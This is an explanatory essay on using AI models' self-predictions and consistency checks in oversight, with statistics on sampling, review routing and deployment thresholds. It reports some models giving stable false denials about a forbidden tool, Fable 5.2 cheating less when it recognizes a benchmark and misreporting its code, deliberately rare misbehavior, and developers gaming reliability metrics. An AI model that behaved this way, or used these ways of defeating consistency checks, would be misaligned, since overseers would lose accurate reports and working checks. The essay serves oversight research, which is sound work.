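For self-predictions, the ground truth is the model's measured behavior. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Always predicting 60% is perfectly consistent, but the average squared gap from the true rates is 0.09. Predicting 90% for the first half and 30% for the second is equally consistent and has no gap, so only the ground-truth term distinguishes the two sets of predictions.

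Their other remedy is to define consistency as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behavior. In the *Self-CTRL* experiments, Pres and colleagues sample a description and a behavior in separate contexts, score how well the description predicts the behavior, and train the model to improve the score. This objective has a trivial solution too, since a model could refuse everything and say so. That model would be useless, but its self-predictions would be accurate, unlike those of a model that had only learned to repeat itself.

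In one experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different chances of heads. The researchers told it the chances for 50 coins. For another 40, they rewarded it when the chance it stated matched its own flips. On the remaining ten coins, the $R^2$ between its stated chances and its flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model told the chances for all 90 other coins reached 0.62.

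In another experiment, models stated rules about which requests they would refuse. After the models were trained to state rules that fit their behavior, another model using those rules predicted refusals with 92% success, up from 36%. Training the models to behave according to their rules cut failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. A language model judged whether responses followed the rules, so vague rules might have received undeserved credit. To guard against this, the researchers had the judge assess responses from several conflicting ethical viewpoints.

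In *Position*, Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still requires someone to decide which inputs should have matching outputs, which may be as hard as specifying good behavior directly. But they argue that it is usually easier to notice that two answers conflict than to write the right one. They also accept that consistency training could make a model too rigid when it should adapt, and that human judges may reward an explanation because it sounds persuasive.

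The ground-truth term prevents trivial solutions, but only where somebody can observe the behavior. Pres and colleagues hope that models will learn to be consistent in general, much as they learned to follow instructions unlike those in their training. The results on the ten held-out coins are encouraging, though those coins closely resembled the ones used in training.

### Models that approve their own mistakes

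People also use consistency in systems where a model checks its own work. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) starts from the intuition that a model will become more accurate if the answers it produces match the answers it accepts. But by the paper's definition, a model is consistent if it produces and accepts only answers it believes are valid, and those beliefs can be false.

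Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of consistency is associated with fewer mistakes. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a soccer field, then denied that the line had all of them. The researchers tested 491 concepts and adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

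The researchers compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models made more of these errors, even after controlling for performance on a medical exam. The coefficient was 1.116 ($p = 0.036$), so a consistency score 0.1 higher went with about 12% higher odds of an error.

One possible reason is that some models approve almost anything they have written. Such a model would score well on many of these tests despite being a poor judge of its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they can't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The link also weakened substantially when they left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Missing a crucial step is also a common medical error, as when a model gives sensible advice but omits the warning signs that call for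 urgent care. The study compared only ten models and did not test whether they caught their own medical errors on review.

Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest using consistency scores to identify models that may need review by humans or other outside checkers instead of self-review. But the scores can't be used to choose which concepts to check within one model. When they compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 ($p = 0.66$), so a model's consistency on a concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes on that concept.

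## What consistency can and cannot decide in oversight

An overseer who asks a model for the same self-prediction in several wordings could use its consistency in three ways. The overseer could ignore predictions that change with the wording, look first at the cases where predictions disagree, or check a consistent model less. Ignoring predictions that change is fairly easy to defend. Looking first at disagreements works for some models and some behaviors, while checking a consistent model less requires evidence beyond consistency.

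### Ignoring predictions that change

A veto relies only on the fact that contradictory predictions can't all be right. If a model answers 30% to one wording of a question and 70% to another, at least one answer is wrong by 20 points or more, whatever the true rate is. In general, answers that span a range of $d$ include at least one that is off by $d/2$ or more. An overseer who needs predictions to be accurate within 10 points therefore has reason to distrust any set that spans more than 20. A mistaken veto also does fairly little harm, because the overseer just does the checking they would have done without a prediction.

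The main objection is that a veto can discard useful answers. Predictions that vary widely are sometimes accurate on average, and a changed prediction can be better than the original, as when a search for bugs lowered an agent's confidence in a faulty patch. The veto should therefore apply only when predictions change across rewordings that give the model no new information and no reason to work harder.

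A strict veto also discards more of a good predictor's predictions as the overseer adds wordings. Suppose a good predictor gives a stray answer 3% of the time. With 20 wordings, a rule that allows no stray answers would discard about 46% of its predictions, because each of those would include at least one. A rule that allows up to two stray answers would discard about 2%.

Models should also be free to answer that they can't predict what they will do. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behavior when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the decision to a person. An overseer who treated "I don't know" as a failed consistency test would encourage confident guesses.

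### Deciding where to look first

Reviewers can rarely examine everything, but they can easily measure disagreement between predictions and use it to choose which cases to review. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and 30% of the 200 unstable ones are wrong, compared with 10% of the 800 stable ones. Reviewers would find 60 errors by checking the 200 unstable predictions, but about 28 by checking 200 at random.

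However, the stable cases contain the other 80 errors, and reviewers who skip them won't discover that 10% of those predictions are wrong. They could instead review 150 unstable cases and 50 random stable ones. They would find about 50 errors instead of 60, but they could estimate how many they were missing.

The bigger problem is that some of the most dangerous errors are very stable. On PropensityBench, ranking cases by disagreement would have put the models' identical denials about the forbidden tool last in the queue, although most of them were false. It would be safer to rank cases by how much harm an error could do, and use disagreement only to choose among cases with similar stakes. Routing by disagreement, like routing by confidence, works for some models and fails for others, so the overseer should first check that a given model's unstable predictions are wrong more often than its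 stable ones.

### Checking a consistent model less

Overseers cannot check everything, and a consistent prediction is probably safer to leave unchecked than one that keeps changing. But inconsistency is much stronger evidence against a model than consistency is in its favor, so passing a consistency test may barely change an overseer's estimate of the model's accuracy.

If consistent models face less checking, developers also have a reason to train a model to repeat one answer, because that is the easiest way to qualify. Ignoring the predictions of inconsistent models creates some of the same pressure, but a model that passes that test only gets its predictions considered.

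Giving a model's stable predictions more credit is more defensible when the credit is based on their measured accuracy. Suppose an overseer checks 59 stable predictions and 59 unstable ones, both chosen at random, and finds no errors in the first group and nine in the second. The overseer could then reasonably check stable predictions less from then on, using consistency only to identify them.

### A test of self-predictions

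Before testing, the overseer should write down which behavior the model has to predict and what counts as a correct prediction. The test could then run as follows:

1. Ask for each prediction in a new conversation, with memory turned off and with the instructions the model will have in deployment. Run the task itself in another conversation.
2. Vary the format and framing as well as the wording. For example, ask for a percentage, for a yes or no, and for which of two situations would produce more of the behavior. Present the failure as trivial in one version and expensive in another.
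3. Keep some rephrasings away from everyone who trains the model or chooses the questions. A model that is consistent only on the familiar versions has learned those versions.
4. Give no credit for constant answers. They may still be true, so keep them for the final step.
5. Ask what a capable AI agent would do, and ask other models the original questions about themselves.
6. Choose cases at random, measure what the model does in them, and compare its behavior with all these predictions.

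Changing the question format, as in the second step, can recover information that a direct question misses. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behavior, instead of how often they would show it, the average correlation between the models' predictions and the measured rates rose from 0.04 to 0.22. On PropensityBench, it rose from 0 to 0.21, perhaps because a model can compare two situations without admitting to a rate in either.

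For the third step, an overseer can copy the procedure from the same study. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts and settings on one part of the data, fixed them, and then used the remaining part once. Without that separation, an overseer could try many questions and keep the ones that happened to work.

The first four steps require no knowledge of the model's behavior, so a model could pass them with a varied and stable account of how AI systems usually act. The fifth step can raise suspicion if the model's answers match the generic ones, but only the measurements in the last step can show which set of answers describes this model best. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the models' answers about themselves did no better than the controls.

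### What a random check can establish

If a share $p$ of a model's predictions is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen predictions contain no errors is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With an error rate of 5% and 59 predictions, this is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. An overseer who checks 59 predictions and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Stricter limits need much larger samples:

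| Error rate to rule out | Predictions to check, if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error doesn't invalidate the test, but it means the overseer needs more checks. To rule out a 5% error rate, the overseer needs 93 checks if one error occurs, or 124 if two do.

Agreement between answers to rephrased questions gives no such limit. If a model gives the same denial regardless of how it would act, then 59 matching denials, or even 59,000, are as likely when the denial is false as when it is true.

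The same difficulty arises when only some errors are stable. Suppose 20% of a model's predictions are wrong, and half of these errors change under enough rewording while the other half never do. If the correct predictions are all stable, discarding the predictions that change removes at most the first half of the errors. The remaining predictions then have an error rate of 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, which further rewording can't reduce. An overseer who doesn't measure the model's behavior can't tell whether that rate is 11%, 1% or 60%.

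An overseer also cannot treat each wording of a question as an independent check and multiply the error probabilities together. Pan and colleagues warn against this mistake in systems that combine several AI agents, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

For the same reason, the 59 checks have to be 59 different cases. If the model predicts a rate, each case also needs repeated runs. Twenty runs without the behavior rule out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs would show no misbehavior in 20 runs about 98% of the time, so confirming "I would never do that" literally would take a very large number of runs. In practice, the overseer has to decide what rate is acceptable.

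A model might exploit this by misbehaving very rarely on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of that ability in which researchers told models to take a certain action 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied a random string or a working procedure for making one, the models sometimes took the action. When they had to find their own source of randomness, none took it in 4,000 samples per setting. This is reassuring about those models, but Anthropic notes that a test of fixed size would be less likely to catch a model that acts even less often than it intends.

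### When deployment differs from the sample

The limit on the error rate applies only to the mix of cases the overseer sampled. Suppose 2% of a model's work involves deleting data, and its predictions about that work are always wrong. A random sample of 59 cases has about a 30% chance of including none of it. The overseer would then correctly certify an overall error rate below 5%, without learning that the model's predictions fail where mistakes do the most harm. If deleting data later grows to 20% of the model's work, the error rate from this source rises from 2% to 20% without any change in the model.

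The remedy is to sample the dangerous work separately. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating tests of AI systems in general on the conditions responsible for most of the risk, because random tests may rarely include them. But tests on chosen hard cases can't be used to estimate how often predictions fail in ordinary use, so an overseer needs random tests as well.

A seemingly minor change of setting can greatly change a model's behavior. Anthropic's tests tracked how often two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, drifted into spiritual language. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% in these conversations but 98% when one copy wrote a monologue. A self-prediction of 5% would have passed a check in the first setting but been far too low in the second.

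Imitating the deployment setting may not solve the problem either. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new scenarios from descriptions of the original ones, then measured behavior in both. The rates of behavior in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with those in the originals, though the correlation was 0.56 for one set of tests, on misbehavior by agents. An overseer who cannot test the real setting should therefore be cautious about a substitute that resembles it.

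Evidence from even a good sample can go out of date, so Pan and colleagues want people to retest the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt, tools or workflow changes. Repeating the consistency test would be a poor substitute, because a system can give the same stock description of itself before and after such a change.

### When the model recognizes the test

Checking a prediction against behavior assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. There is some evidence against this for Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the model in a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt a model into cheating, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1,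 whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

If Fable 5.2 had predicted a rate of 7%, a check in the labeled environment would have confirmed it, but the prediction would have been 27 points too low in the unlabeled one. We don't know the rate in real use, since both environments were artificial. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

The measurements also have to come from the work itself. In some of peralice's runs, Fable 5.2 falsely claimed that its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code. The claim was convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automated graders of wrongly reporting cheating. An overseer who compared the model's prediction with its later account of its work would only have been comparing two self-reports.

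In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers measure how often models recognize tests more thoroughly than they measure how this affects the models' behavior. In Anthropic's behavioral audit, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's. A score of 6 means that readouts of the model's internal activity connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. But cheema argues that Anthropic's system card, its published safety report on the model, gives little idea of how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

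Running the same cases with and without signs of a test would help measure how much those signs affect the results. Overseers can also draw part of their sample from real use by asking a model to predict its behavior on tasks users are about to assign, then checking the logs. This is safer for ordinary work than for rare, serious misconduct, where the harm might occur before overseers can check the prediction.

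### What laboratories do now

Anthropic already tests whether some of its models' self-reports are consistent. For its card on Mythos 5.1, an older Claude model interviewed the new one about its circumstances, such as whether it is conscious and how it feels about being retired. The interviewer conducted about 25 interviews for each of 41 starting questions, varying its style, persona and follow-up questions. A language model then rated how consistent the answers were. The average rating was 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means the model took essentially the same position each time.

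The researchers also had some interviewers lead the model toward positive answers and others toward negative ones. This moved its rating of its own situation by 0.69 points on average on a seven-point scale. Leading questions are a harder test than neutral rewording, and an overseer could also use them to test self-predictions.

These interviews are part of an assessment of the model's welfare, and Anthropic doesn't compare the answers with measured behavior. Many of the questions, such as those about consciousness, have no behavior to compare with. In 93.9% of its responses, the model mentioned that training might have shaped its positive answers. Mythos 5.1 also made the same substantive points as Claude Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't find this surprising, since these views may be influenced most by stable documents such as the constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude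 to have. A shared source like this would make answers consistent both within a model and between models.

The interviews seem to have continued with the next release, since Mowshowitz (2026) includes them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that model's card. Mowshowitz found few surprises in the card's welfare section.

Decisions about risk appear to rest on evidence other than models' self-predictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organizes its case about misalignment around eight claims, on matters such as models' hidden capabilities and how well safeguards would limit the harm. None of the eight is about what models predict they will do. OpenAI added automated monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, although this takes significant computing power. The monitoring tracks what the model does instead of relying on what it says about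 itself. Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, have studied whether stated preferences predict behavior, but as research, not as a condition for releasing a model.

### Thresholds before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues propose that an organization could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial isolated from real systems into real use. They compare this with aviation, where systems must meet certification requirements before entering service. A customer-service agent might have to meet set levels of consistency and predictability, while an agent that writes code might face stricter rules about destructive operations.

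The requirements would be stricter for more independent agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately.

This proposal concerns consistent behavior, so the organization has to run each task several times, and those runs also show how often the agent succeeds. A developer could meet a threshold for consistent self-predictions without running any tasks, so that threshold would lack the safeguard of a measured success rate. It would make sense only as a requirement to meet before the behavioral check.

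Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability metrics by improving the scores without fixing the failures, which would create a false sense of security. They also worry that organizations will treat a good score as sufficient for deployment when it is only necessary. They want human oversight, sandboxed testing and incident monitoring to continue regardless of the scores.

A developer can game even the check against behavior by repeating it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 5%, on 59 random cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing with no errors, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. An overseer who sees only that result will think that version is better than the others. To prevent this, the developer would have to report every attempt, and someone else would have to test the passing version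 on new cases.
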